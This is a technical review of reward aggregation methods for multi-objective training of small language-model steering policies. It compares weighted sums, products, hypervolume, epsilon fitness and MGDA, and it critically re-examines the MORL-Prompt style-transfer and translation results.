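| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.08 | −0.70 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −1.10 |

The balanced output ranks first on the product and the hypervolume contribution, and last on the average and the epsilon fitness. Its epsilon fitness is lowest for any κ because each lopsided output needs only 0.3 to match it, while the other outputs need at least 0.4 to match a lopsided one. The epsilon fitness measures how hard an output is for the others to match, not how balanced it is.

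GRPO's normalisation gives even small gaps full weight, so the balanced output's advantage is +1.41 under the product and the contribution, but −1.41 under the average and the epsilon fitness.

But if the group includes a second output with scores (0.5, 0.5), removing either one leaves the hypervolume unchanged. Both then have a contribution of 0, and the balanced outputs drop from first to last. Wang, Yang and colleagues chose the epsilon indicator partly because hypervolume contributions shrink towards zero when the answers in a group are very similar.

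When the epsilon indicator compares whole sets, it is the smallest amount that, added to every score in one set, lets that set match every vector in the other. P needs 0.3 to match Q, and Q needs 0.4 to match P, so P is slightly ahead. Because only the largest gap counts, the indicator can miss real differences. *Dominance Move* shows two sets that each need exactly 1 to match the other, although one covers the Pareto front much better. As with the weighted sum, adding a constant to a reward for all outputs doesn't affect the comparison, but rescaling a single reward can.

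### Combining gradients instead of rewards

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) keeps the rewards separate and combines their gradients. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, developed it to find a step that improves every objective at once. For rewards, each update has three steps:

1. Compute a gradient *g<sub>i</sub>* for each reward, which is the direction in the policy's parameters that raises the average of that reward fastest.
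2. Find the weights λ<sub>i</sub>, none negative and all adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible.
3. Move the parameters in the direction of the combined gradient.

The second step solves

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\Big\|\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2$$

For two rewards, Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the answer directly:

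$$\lambda_1 = \frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2},\qquad \lambda_2 = 1-\lambda_1$$

with λ<sub>1</sub> set to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, the content gradient is (3, −1) and the style gradient is (−1, 1). The formula gives λ<sub>1</sub> = 6/20 = 0.3, so the combined gradient is 0.3 × (3, −1) + 0.7 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.4). The dot product of a step with a reward's gradient is the rate at which that reward changes. For this step it is 0.2 for both rewards, so both improve. Averaging the two gradients instead gives (1, 0), which raises content at a rate of 3 but lowers style at a rate of 1.

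The shortest combination works because of its geometry. All weighted averages of two gradients end on the line between their tips, and the shortest ends at the point nearest zero. If this point lies between the tips, the combined gradient is perpendicular to the line, so it has the same dot product with both gradients. If the point is one of the tips, following the shorter gradient alone improves both rewards.

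If the shortest combination has length zero, no small step can improve every reward, and training stops. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary, and Désidéri proves that the algorithm converges to one. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but Sener and Koltun note that the reverse may not be true.

The example also shows why MGDA can be slow. It improves both rewards at a rate of 0.2, whereas averaging the gradients raises the content reward 15 times as fast. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods, and it can end anywhere on the Pareto front, with no setting to control where.

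MGDA needs a separate backward pass for each reward, which Sener and Koltun see as a serious computational burden for large networks. The extra passes matter much less for a small steering policy, where most of the computation is sampling from the frozen model. A bigger problem in reinforcement learning is that each gradient is a noisy estimate, so a step calculated to improve every reward may still lower one.

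MGDA also does nothing to balance individual outputs. If a policy chooses between P and Q, making P more likely raises the average content and style scores at the same rate. The two gradients point in the same direction, so MGDA moves towards P, as the weighted sum does.

### From scoring optimisers to training a policy

Hypervolume began as a way to compare optimisation programs. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested programs that evolve a population of solutions to a packing problem, choosing from up to 750 items to maximise the profit from two, three or four knapsacks at once. Each run produced the set of all solutions that were not dominated by any other solution found in that run. They scored this set by the "size of the space covered", measured from zero. They warned that this could overrate solutions in some parts of the front, and added a second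 measure, the share of one program's solutions that another program's solutions match or dominate.

Rewarding spread makes sense when an engineer can look through the whole set, choose one solution and discard the rest. If P, Q and R were three such sets, R would be the best, because its point (0.9, 0.9) dominates every point in the other two. But the user of a steering policy normally gets one output, and with R that output is bad 127 times out of 128. Selecting the best of several outputs, as Deng and colleagues did with 32 rewrites per sentence, improves the odds, but 32 samples from R would still include the good output only 22% of the time.

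Optimisation researchers first used hypervolume and the epsilon indicator for scoring, but soon used them to guide the search too. *Indicator-Based Selection in Multiobjective Search* (Zitzler and Künzli, 2004) introduced the exponential fitness that Wang, Yang and colleagues later adapted for GRPO. In an evolutionary program, the indicator determines which solutions stay in the population, and a good solution can stay there until the end, whereas training a language model only makes good outputs more likely and doesn't keep them.

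In work on language models, Jafari and colleagues use hypervolume itself as the training reward. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train on a weighted sum multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is higher when the latest version of the model increases the hypervolume of the set of best versions so far. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel this factor, but the factor can matter in algorithms that skip that step.

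*APEX* uses hypervolume only to evaluate finished models, with the untrained model as the reference point. Each model has one vector of average scores, so its hypervolume is the product of its four improvements. A model trained only to render text correctly raised its text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but its image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32, so its hypervolume was zero. Because the scores are averages over many images, a high hypervolume doesn't mean that any single image is good on all four measures. With the reference point at zero, the same method would give P a score of 0.3025 and Q a score of 0.25.

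The time needed to compute hypervolume also depends on whether it is measured for one vector or a set. A single vector takes one multiplication per objective. For a set, a simple method cuts the region into slices along one objective, measures each slice in the remaining objectives and adds up the results. Its worst-case running time grows as *n*<sup>*m*−1</sup> for *n* vectors and *m* objectives. With 128 outputs, *n*<sup>*m*−1</sup> is about 16,000 for three rewards and 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> for ten.

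Faster methods exist, and Guerreiro and colleagues list one for three objectives whose time grows as *n* log *n*. But exact calculation is #P-hard, according to *Approximating the least hypervolume contributor* (2008), so no method is likely to stay fast as the number of objectives grows. With many objectives, researchers usually estimate the hypervolume by drawing random points and counting how many fall inside the dominated region. For the two to four rewards in most steering experiments, exact calculation takes far less time than generating the outputs.

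## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can and cannot reach

With a fixed list of options, some trade-offs on the Pareto front never get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. This common objection to weighted sums mostly doesn't apply to the average scores of a policy that can choose at random, but users don't always care about the average.

### The convex-hull objection

Suppose a developer is choosing among three steering policies for rewriting sentences. Every output scores (1, 0) on content and style under the content policy, (0, 1) under the style policy, and (0.45, 0.45) under the balanced policy. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

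If the weighted sum gives content weight *w* and style weight 1 − *w*, the content policy scores *w*, the style policy scores 1 − *w* and the balanced policy scores 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never wins. Under the product reward, the balanced policy scores 0.2025 and the other two score 0.

On a graph of content against style, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last attainable point, and changing the weights only tilts the line. The balanced policy lies just inside the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the sliding line always passes it before reaching one of the others. Maximising a weighted sum can therefore reach only points on the convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the attainable points.

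This problem is well known in optimisation. Das and Dennis (1997) discussed it in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* distinguishes the convex hull from the Pareto front for the same reason. Researchers now raise it for language models too. Lu, Wang and colleagues use it to argue against fixed weights, and Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ParetoHqD* that if the whole front curves inwards, a weighted sum can reach only the two endpoints.

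If every weight is positive, the option with the highest weighted sum is always on the Pareto front, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. The objection to weighted sums is that they can miss other options on the front.

### Randomising fills the dents

The developer can also toss a coin for each input to choose between the content policy and the style policy. This mixture averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the balanced policy's (0.45, 0.45). If mixtures are allowed and only averages matter, maximizing the weighted sum correctly rules out the balanced policy.

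The same argument works for any policy that makes one choice per input, such as which prompt to write. Its average reward vector is the sum over prompts of each prompt's probability times that prompt's average reward vector. Mixing two policies' probabilities therefore mixes their averages in the same proportions:

$$J(\alpha\pi_1+(1-\alpha)\pi_2)=\alpha J(\pi_1)+(1-\alpha)J(\pi_2)$$

Every point on the line between two attainable averages is then attainable too, so the set of attainable averages is convex (it has no dents).

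Tasks with many steps are harder, because a policy that sees only the current state can't remember a coin toss from the start. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of attainable averages is convex even then, and that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Their result assumes:

- a finite number of states and actions
- bounded rewards
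- a task that goes on forever, with later rewards discounted
- a free choice among all stationary policies, which are rules that give each action a probability in each state.

According to Lu, Herman and Yu, researchers had believed for over a decade that this set was irregular. But its convexity also follows from older work on constrained decision problems, and *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) had already stated that the Pareto front and the convex hull coincide for stochastic policies.

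The result weakens the argument that weighted sums miss some trade-offs in language models because the mapping from a model's parameters to its average rewards is highly non-convex. Lu, Wang and colleagues point out this non-convexity, but what a weighted sum can reach depends on the shape of the set of attainable averages, which can be convex even if the mapping is not.

### Ties on flat faces

More than one policy can maximise the same weighted sum. Lu, Herman and Yu illustrate this with a problem that has two states and two actions. Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies earn (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2).

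If the weight on the first reward is below 1/6, the weighted sum selects (4, 8.5). Between 1/6 and 1/2 it selects (6.5, 8), and above 1/2 it selects (12.5, 2). It never selects (10, 2.5), but a policy that chooses randomly between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) can average (10, 4.5), which is better.

But the developer can't get (10, 4.5) by choosing weights either. This point lies on the edge between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). At a weight of exactly 1/2, every point on that edge has the same weighted sum, so training could end at any of them. At 0.501, only the endpoint (12.5, 2) is best.

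Lu, Herman and Yu solve this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy's choices times a constant α. The bonus makes the flat edges curve, so each set of weights has one best result, which changes smoothly with the weights.

In the rewriting example, the best policy then chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(score/α). With α = 0.1 and equal weights, it uses the content and style options 38% of the time each and the balanced option 23% of the time. Increasing the weight on content to 0.51 raises the content option's share to 42%. Without the bonus, its share would jump to 100%.

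On four simulated robot tasks, an algorithm with this bonus did better than earlier methods based on weighted sums, but it did worse when the bonus was too large. RLPrompt's soft Q-learning includes a similar bonus during training.

### Average scores or single outputs

Randomising doesn't produce any balanced outputs. Half of the mixture's rewrites keep the content and miss the style, and the other half do the reverse. The order of averaging and multiplying therefore determines whether the mixture or the balanced policy looks better:

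| Policy | Average scores | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Style | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Half content, half style | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Balanced | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

Researchers have names for the two orders. If *u* is the user's utility function, they are

$$\text{scalarised expected return (SER)} = u(\mathbb{E}[r]),\qquad \text{expected scalarised return (ESR)} = \mathbb{E}[u(r)]$$

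With a weighted sum the two are equal, but with a product they can differ, as the table shows.

The right order depends on how people use the policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends SER when the policy runs many times and the rewards add up, according to *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024). Compute use adds up this way, since one long answer and one short answer use as much as two medium ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives medical treatment as an example for ESR. Each patient cares about their own balance of cure and side effects, not the average over all patients.

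Rewriting a sentence is more like treating a patient, because each user reads one output and doesn't benefit from the style of outputs other users get. ESR is therefore the right measure, and the convexity result doesn't answer the objection because it concerns averages. The user wants the balanced output, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. GRPO makes this worse because its normalisation gives even the small gap between 0.5 and 0.45 as much effect as a large one.

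Some papers conflate the two orders. Gu and colleagues, for example, define their objectives as average rewards over outputs but illustrate the objection with the scores of individual responses. Those scores can form a front that curves inwards even when the averages do not.

ESR makes training harder in longer tasks because the value of the next reward depends on the rewards the policy has already received. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, therefore use a method that tracks the time and the rewards so far. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, applying the utility function at each step and adding up the results, which treats every step as a separate trade-off. Most steering systems avoid the difficulty with ESR because the scores arrive only once, when the output is complete. The product is then an ordinary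 single reward, and GRPO can maximise its average unchanged.

A single utility function may not capture everything a user cares about. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality to the whole distribution of returns, so whether a policy is optimal depends on more than its average return.

### Small policies and greedy choices

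Even for averages, the convexity result may not apply to a small steering policy, because it assumes that the developer can choose any probabilities. Suppose the policy is a fixed vector added to the frozen model's activations. The vector halfway between a content vector and a style vector has its own effects, which can differ from those of picking one of the two at random. The set of attainable averages can therefore be non-convex.

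Greedy selection, which RLPrompt uses to fix a single prompt after training, causes a second problem. Suppose that after training with equal weights, the policy picks a content prompt 51% of the time and a style prompt 49% of the time, and that these score (1, 0) and (0, 1), as above. The training averages would look balanced, at (0.51, 0.49), but the deployed prompt could score (1, 0).

Once the developer has to pick one prompt, each possible prompt contributes a single point and the original objection applies again. The frozen model can still produce different outputs from the same prompt, but the developer can't freely choose the mixture of outputs. The dents could be very shallow because there are so many possible five-token prompts, so the loss may be small in practice.

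The developer can restore convexity by keeping two policies and choosing between them at random for each input. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for neural networks in general. It is especially practical for steering vectors, which take up little memory. The random choice gives intermediate trade-offs on average, but each output still comes from one policy or the other.

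### Hypervolume as an average of simpler rules

Hypervolume is closer to scalarisation than it looks. Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, prove that it is an average over many rules that each turn a reward vector into one number:

$$H(S)=c_m\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\left[\max_{r\in S}\;\min_i\left(\max\Big(0,\frac{r_i-b_i}{\lambda_i}\Big)\right)^m\right],\qquad c_m=\frac{\pi^{m/2}}{2^m\,\Gamma(m/2+1)}$$

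Here *S* is a set of reward vectors with *m* scores each, *b* is the reference point, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The weight vector λ is drawn uniformly at random from all vectors of length 1 with no negative entries.

In a given direction, the minimum is the distance from the reference point to the edge of a vector's box, and the outer maximum is the largest such distance among all the vectors. Averaging the *m*th power of this largest distance over all directions gives the volume, up to the constant factor. With two rewards, this is the usual formula for area in polar coordinates.

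To check this for a single vector (*a*, *b*), set the reference point to zero and write the direction as (cos θ, sin θ). The distance to the edge is *a*/cos θ up to the corner of the box, where tan θ<sub>0</sub> = *b*/*a*, and *b*/sin θ after it. The average squared distance is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\left[\int_0^{\theta_0}\frac{a^2}{\cos^2\theta}\,d\theta+\int_{\theta_0}^{\pi/2}\frac{b^2}{\sin^2\theta}\,d\theta\right]=\frac{2}{\pi}(ab+ab)=\frac{4ab}{\pi}$$

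Multiplying by *c*<sub>2</sub> = π/4 gives *ab*, the area of the box. For the balanced output, that is 0.2025.

The product reward is therefore also an average of scalarisations, but each of them depends on the score that is lowest relative to its weight. Even a single rule of this kind can select the balanced output: with equal weights, it gives that output 0.405 and the content and style outputs 0. A weighted sum cannot reach dents because it is linear, not because it is a scalarisation.

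A reward for a set of outputs has to take the highest score in each direction of the objective space before averaging over directions. Different outputs can then score highest in different directions, which is why hypervolume favors sets whose outputs are spread across the trade-offs.

Zhang and Golovin use the theorem to search for a whole front. At each step, their method draws a random direction and optimises the single score that direction defines. The method beat other scalarisations on standard test functions, but by a smaller margin when the front was even somewhat convex.

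### Evidence from multi-task learning

Most of the evidence on how much weighted sums lose in practice comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, each with its own loss. Specialised optimisers such as MGDA are meant to do better than a weighted sum of these losses.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of these optimisers with a plain sum of the losses, which they combined with standard single-task techniques such as dropout and early stopping. No optimiser consistently beat the plain sum on three image benchmarks or on reinforcement learning with sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. Training on the 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with three of the specialised optimisers.

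They suggest that the specialised optimisers looked better because they reduce overfitting. MGDA, for example, can stop at a Pareto-stationary point before it has fully minimised the sum. Early stopping has a similar effect and requires no extra computation.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also tuned the weights, training 54 models to translate English into French and Chinese with nine weightings and six learning rates. They deliberately used a small network to make the tasks compete, but the results of all the specialised optimisers still fell on the front traced by these weighted sums. For French and Romanian, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave better results on test data than any specialised optimiser.

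Poor tuning probably explains many of the earlier claims. Switching among only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. Papers had also reported error rates from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA on the same face-recognition benchmark.

Hu and colleagues reply with a theoretical result for a simple linear network with a shared layer and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as tasks, every task can reach its best result at once. If it has fewer, the tasks compete, and the attainable results form several curved surfaces that meet in valleys. Balanced trade-offs can lie in these valleys, where no weighted sum can reach them.

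They prove when weighted sums can reach the whole front for two cases, a layer with one unit and a layer with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. With one unit, it must be possible to flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Three tasks that are all negatively correlated with each other fail this test, since flipping one fixes two pairs but leaves the third negative. For random tasks, the chance of passing falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows. (The proof that this condition is necessary makes some technical assumptions about the front when there are more than three tasks.)

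Hu and colleagues also trained such a network to predict the forces in three joints of a robot arm. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well while the rest do poorly. MGDA found a balanced solution in the middle.

The two positions are compatible. Hu and colleagues accept Xin and colleagues' experimental findings but note that the supporting theory assumes convex losses, which modern networks don't have. Their own theory covers only linear networks, but it suggests that a very small policy is more likely than a large one to have trade-offs that a weighted sum can't reach.

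A more basic limitation of the multi-task experiments, for steering, is that no single output has to satisfy two conflicting goals. A network that labels faces gives a separate answer for each attribute, and a translation model writes French and Chinese separately. Averages are a reasonable measure for such tasks, but they may not be when one sentence has to be both faithful and positive.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) fine-tune one language model on conflicting rewards. The model is given the weights in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and its reward is a weighted sum with those weights. Training shifts towards the weights the model currently handles worst. This method gave the best Pareto front on most of their tasks and took 8.95 GPU hours, a tenth of the GPU time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights.

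When the goals were humour and helpfulness, the front collapsed if training weights were drawn mostly from the middle of the range, and recovered if they were drawn from near the ends. A poor front may therefore be due to the choice of training weights rather than a limit of weighted sums. Lee and colleagues define each objective as an average over responses, so a model could do well on both goals by being funny in some answers and helpful in others.

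## MORL-Prompt: averaging, product, hypervolume and common gradient compared

Jafari and colleagues trained the same small prompt-writing model with four rules: the average, the mean product, hypervolume and MGDA, which searches for an update that improves every reward. The product rule gave much more balanced scores on one task. On the other, the average did about as well as the product and slightly better than hypervolume.

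### The set-up

The prompt writer is the one from RLPrompt, a 3.1-million-parameter MLP inside a frozen distilGPT-2. It learns by soft Q-learning to write five tokens. Each task has three rewards:

| | Style transfer | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Modern English into Shakespeare's English | German into English |
| Frozen model | GPT-2 | flan-T5-small |
| Training sentences | 100 | 200 |
| Reward 1 | Content: BERTScore against the input | Content: BERTScore against a reference translation |
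| Reward 2 | Style: a classifier trained on Shakespeare | BLEU against the reference translation |
| Reward 3 | Positive sentiment: a classifier | Positive sentiment: the same classifier |

BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words of two texts, so a good paraphrase can score well even when its BLEU score is low.

At each of 12,000 steps, the policy writes eight prompts for an input and the frozen model produces 128 outputs from each. That makes 1,024 outputs per step and about 12.3 million per run. With three random seeds for every combination of rule and task, the experiment took 24 runs of 20 to 24 hours each.

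Jafari and colleagues say they did not test larger models because of the computing cost. One run of this experiment would cost about $1,900 at the price Asawa and colleagues paid for calls to a cheap commercial model, if every output needed its own call.

They also had reason to prefer GPT-2 because it is bad at style transfer on its own, so the output depends more on the prompt. This should make differences between the rules easier to see, but those differences could be smaller in a modern instruction-following model.

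The conflicts between the rewards are partly artificial. Shakespeare wrote comedies as well as tragedies, so a text can be both Shakespearean and cheerful. The style and sentiment rewards conflict mostly over single words. For example, adding "AWESOME" raises the sentiment score and ruins the style. In translation, the sentiment reward is an odd goal, because a faithful translation of a sad sentence is sad. The other two translation rewards hardly conflict, since both compare the output with the same reference.

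### From 1,024 outputs to one update

The average, product and hypervolume rules differ only in step 4 of the training loop:

1. The policy samples eight prompts for an input sentence.
2. The frozen model writes 128 outputs for each prompt.
3. The program gives every output three scores.
4. The program turns each prompt's 128 reward vectors into one number. This is the average of all the scores, the mean of the 128 products, or the hypervolume of the whole set, measured from zero.
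5. The program computes the soft Q-learning loss from these numbers and updates the MLP.

Jafari and colleagues call the product and hypervolume rules "volume-based" and say the mean product approximates the expected volume, although the two rules can favour different prompts.

MGDA starts with the same three steps and then continues as follows:

4. The program computes a separate soft Q-learning loss for each reward.
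5. It finds the MGDA weights for the gradients of these losses with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts some weight towards a single gradient.
6. It moves the MLP's parameters in the direction that lowers the weighted losses.

(Anyone implementing this should follow the paper's pseudo-code. The written update rule has a sign error that would make the losses rise.)

With this loss, MGDA turns out to be a weighted sum too. Write log π for the log-probability of the whole prompt and *V* for the constant term in RLPrompt's main loss. The gradient of each loss is linear in its reward and the weights add up to 1, so the combined gradient is

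$$\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla\mathcal L_i=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i r_i-V-\log\pi\Big)\nabla\log\pi\Big]$$

This is the gradient for a single reward, Σλ<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>, so MGDA trains on a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. Like any weighted sum, it does not balance individual outputs.

MGDA's guarantee of improving all objectives at once also applies to the losses, not the rewards. The content loss falls as the prompt probabilities get closer to being proportional to *e* raised to the content reward. If the policy already favours prompts with high content rewards more strongly than that, lowering the content loss will lower the content score.

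### Results

The table gives the average scores over the three seeds. For each method, Jafari and colleagues used the checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) with the highest mean product.

| Task and rule | Content | Style or BLEU | Sentiment | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Style transfer** | | | | | |
| Average | 19.56 | 79.25 | 38.28 | 45.69 | 30.91 |
| Product | 34.58 | 57.78 | 35.11 | 42.49 | 36.04 |
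| Hypervolume | 25.39 | 67.91 | 38.76 | 44.02 | 32.44 |
| MGDA | 22.37 | 66.51 | 38.11 | 42.33 | 31.16 |
| **Translation** | | | | | |
| Average | 32.07 | 32.00 | 46.36 | 36.81 | 65.48 |
| Product | 32.95 | 31.70 | 46.47 | 37.04 | 65.98 |
| Hypervolume | 31.18 | 30.51 | 48.69 | 36.79 | 63.21 |
| MGDA | 31.46 | 31.85 | 46.03 | 36.45 | 62.87 |

In style transfer, averaging produced text that sounded like Shakespeare but had little to do with the input. This is the objective collapse that Jafari and colleagues set out to prevent. The product rule raised content by 15 points but lowered style by 21 and sentiment by 3.

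Averaging achieved the highest average, which is what its reward measures. Whether the product rule's result is better depends on how much the user cares about content.

The product scores seem too high to be on the same scale as the individual rewards. The product of scores between 0 and 1 is never larger than the smallest of them, so the mean product can't exceed the lowest average reward. Yet on translation the product scores are above 60, higher than every individual reward, and in style transfer they exceed the content score in all four rows. The paper doesn't explain this, but the numbers would make sense if the products were multiplied by 1,000 and the other scores by 100.

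If so, the column shows how strongly the rewards conflict. For style transfer, the mean product is about half the product of the three average scores, so outputs that do well on one reward tend to do badly on another. For translation, it is about 1.4 times the product of the averages, so the scores tend to be high on the same outputs. That would explain why the choice of rule matters much more in style transfer.

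### How averaging loses the content

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study objective collapse in language models that train directly on several rewards. They prove that a small training step changes the average of reward *r<sub>m</sub>* by

$$\Delta r_m=\eta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)\big]+O(\eta^2)$$

Here *s* is the combined score, η is the step size, and the covariance is over the outputs sampled for one input. A reward rises if outputs that score high on it also tend to have a high combined score, and falls if they tend to have a low one. The same argument applies when the policy samples prompts instead of answers.

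Suppose the sampled prompts vary more in style than in content, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, and the two scores have a correlation of −0.5. Their covariance is then −0.015. If the combined score is the plain average of the two, the covariances with it are

- content: 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.015) = −0.0025
- style: 0.5 × (0.09 − 0.015) = +0.0375.

Training therefore raises style and lowers content, although both have the same weight.

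Now suppose the prompts average 0.2 on content and 0.8 on style. Near that point, the product acts roughly like a weighted sum with weights of 0.8 on content and 0.2 on style. The covariances become +0.005 for content and +0.006 for style, so both improve. This likely explains the style-transfer results, though Jafari and colleagues didn't test it.

Lu and Jiang also show that collapse still happens in newer and larger models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base reached 53.5% on maths problems when they trained it on accuracy alone, but only 35.9% when they added rewards for clarity and conciseness. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, becoming more faithful to the source but covering almost none of it.

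However, collapse depended heavily on the model. An objective collapsed in 19 of 30 training runs on maths, and 18 of those 19 runs were on two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three rewards, and only the plain weighted sum caused a collapse. Jafari and colleagues used one frozen model per task, so their ranking of the rules could easily change with another model.

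The covariance rule doesn't predict every collapse either. Maths accuracy fell from a peak of 50% to 36% even though its covariance with the combined score was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the fact that the rule describes only one small step at a time.

### Do the volume rules do better?

According to the abstract, methods that directly optimise volume perform and balance the rewards better than methods that look for an update direction that helps every reward. Read literally, this compares the product and hypervolume rules with MGDA, and the results mostly support it. Both rules have higher product and average scores than MGDA on both tasks, although hypervolume's lead on the product score for translation is only 0.34 points.

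MGDA is also easy to beat. In style transfer, the hypervolume rule did better on all three rewards. In translation, plain averaging did.

The introduction makes the stronger claim that volume-based methods are the most effective and balance the rewards substantially better than the baselines. In style transfer, the product rule raises the product score 17% above averaging, which supports the claim, while hypervolume raises it 5%. In translation, averaging scores 65.48, which is higher than hypervolume's 63.21 and only 0.5 below the product rule.

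Balance can also be measured without the product, by looking at the lowest of the three rewards and its distance from the highest:

| Rule | Style transfer: lowest reward | Gap to highest | Translation: lowest reward | Gap to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.56 | 59.69 | 32.00 | 14.36 |
| Product | 34.58 | 23.20 | 31.70 | 14.77 |
| Hypervolume | 25.39 | 42.52 | 30.51 | 18.18 |
| MGDA | 22.37 | 44.14 | 31.46 | 14.57 |

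The product rule is clearly the most balanced in style transfer. In translation, averaging narrowly comes first and hypervolume comes last on both measures.

Jafari and colleagues nevertheless report objective collapse for averaging on translation, based on scatter plots of one reward against another. The overall averages show no collapse, but each point in the plots is the average of 128 outputs for one prompt and one input, so the plots could show failures on particular sentences that disappear in the overall averages.

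The experiment also doesn't test a weighted sum with unequal weights, which is an obvious competitor. If content gets a weight of 0.5 and the other two rewards get 0.25 each, the product-trained policy scores 40.5 in style transfer and the average-trained policy scores 39.2. A developer who cared more about content could have trained with these weights and might have reached a similar balance. In multi-task learning, Xin and colleagues found that tuned weights matched the specialised methods. The style-transfer result shows that equal weights were a poor choice for balance, but it doesn't rule out achieving balance with other weights.

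### One good output among 128

One example from Jafari and colleagues shows how much a single output can raise the hypervolume. With a prompt from the hypervolume rule, GPT-2 turned "Be brave like the lion and proud" into "Be thou like the lion and proud." The output scored 77.4 on content, 98.1 on style and 80.1 on sentiment, so its product is 0.61. Any set of 128 outputs that contains it has a hypervolume of at least 0.61, even if the other 127 score zero. The mean product for this rule is only about 0.03, if the product column is in thousandths.

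With so many samples, hypervolume also stops distinguishing good prompts from mediocre ones. Suppose one prompt gives an excellent output 5% of the time, another does so 50% of the time, and all their other outputs score zero. A batch of 128 outputs from the first prompt contains at least one excellent output 99.9% of the time. If the excellent outputs have similar scores, both prompts get almost the same hypervolume in nearly every batch, so training barely favors the second prompt, even though its mean product is ten times as high.

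The translation results fit this explanation. The hypervolume rule has the highest sentiment score and the lowest content and BLEU scores, as one might expect if training rewards a few unusually positive outputs and ignores the quality of the rest. But this can't be confirmed without the scores of individual outputs.

The comparison may also be a bit unfair to the hypervolume rule, because it scores the average output, while the rule trains the policy to produce a set with some very good members. A user who generates many outputs and keeps the best one, as Deng and colleagues did, might prefer the hypervolume rule's prompts. The results don't include the hypervolume that each policy reached, so they don't show whether the rule achieved a high hypervolume.

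### Why MGDA lagged behind

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which adapts MGDA for tuning language models, points out that when the gradients differ greatly in size, the smallest one largely determines the direction of the update. This problem may have occurred here.

For example, if the content gradient is (10, 0) and the sentiment gradient is (0, 1), MGDA puts 99% of the weight on sentiment. The combined gradient is about (0.1, 1), so both rewards improve at a rate of about 1. Averaging the gradients would improve content at a rate of 50 and sentiment at 0.5.

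In style transfer, the sentiment score stayed between 35 and 39 under every rule, so the prompts may have had little influence on it. If its gradient was small for this reason, MGDA gave much of the weight to the reward that was hardest to change. With only eight prompts per step, sampling noise can also easily make the estimated direction of a small gradient wrong.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

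The product score was the product rule's training reward, the criterion for choosing checkpoints and the main measure in the final comparison, so the product rule was always likely to win. Jafari and colleagues defend the measure as the best summary of balanced performance, which is reasonable if every output has to meet all three goals. The product rule's higher content score in style transfer is more convincing, because the rule was not trained to maximise content on its own.

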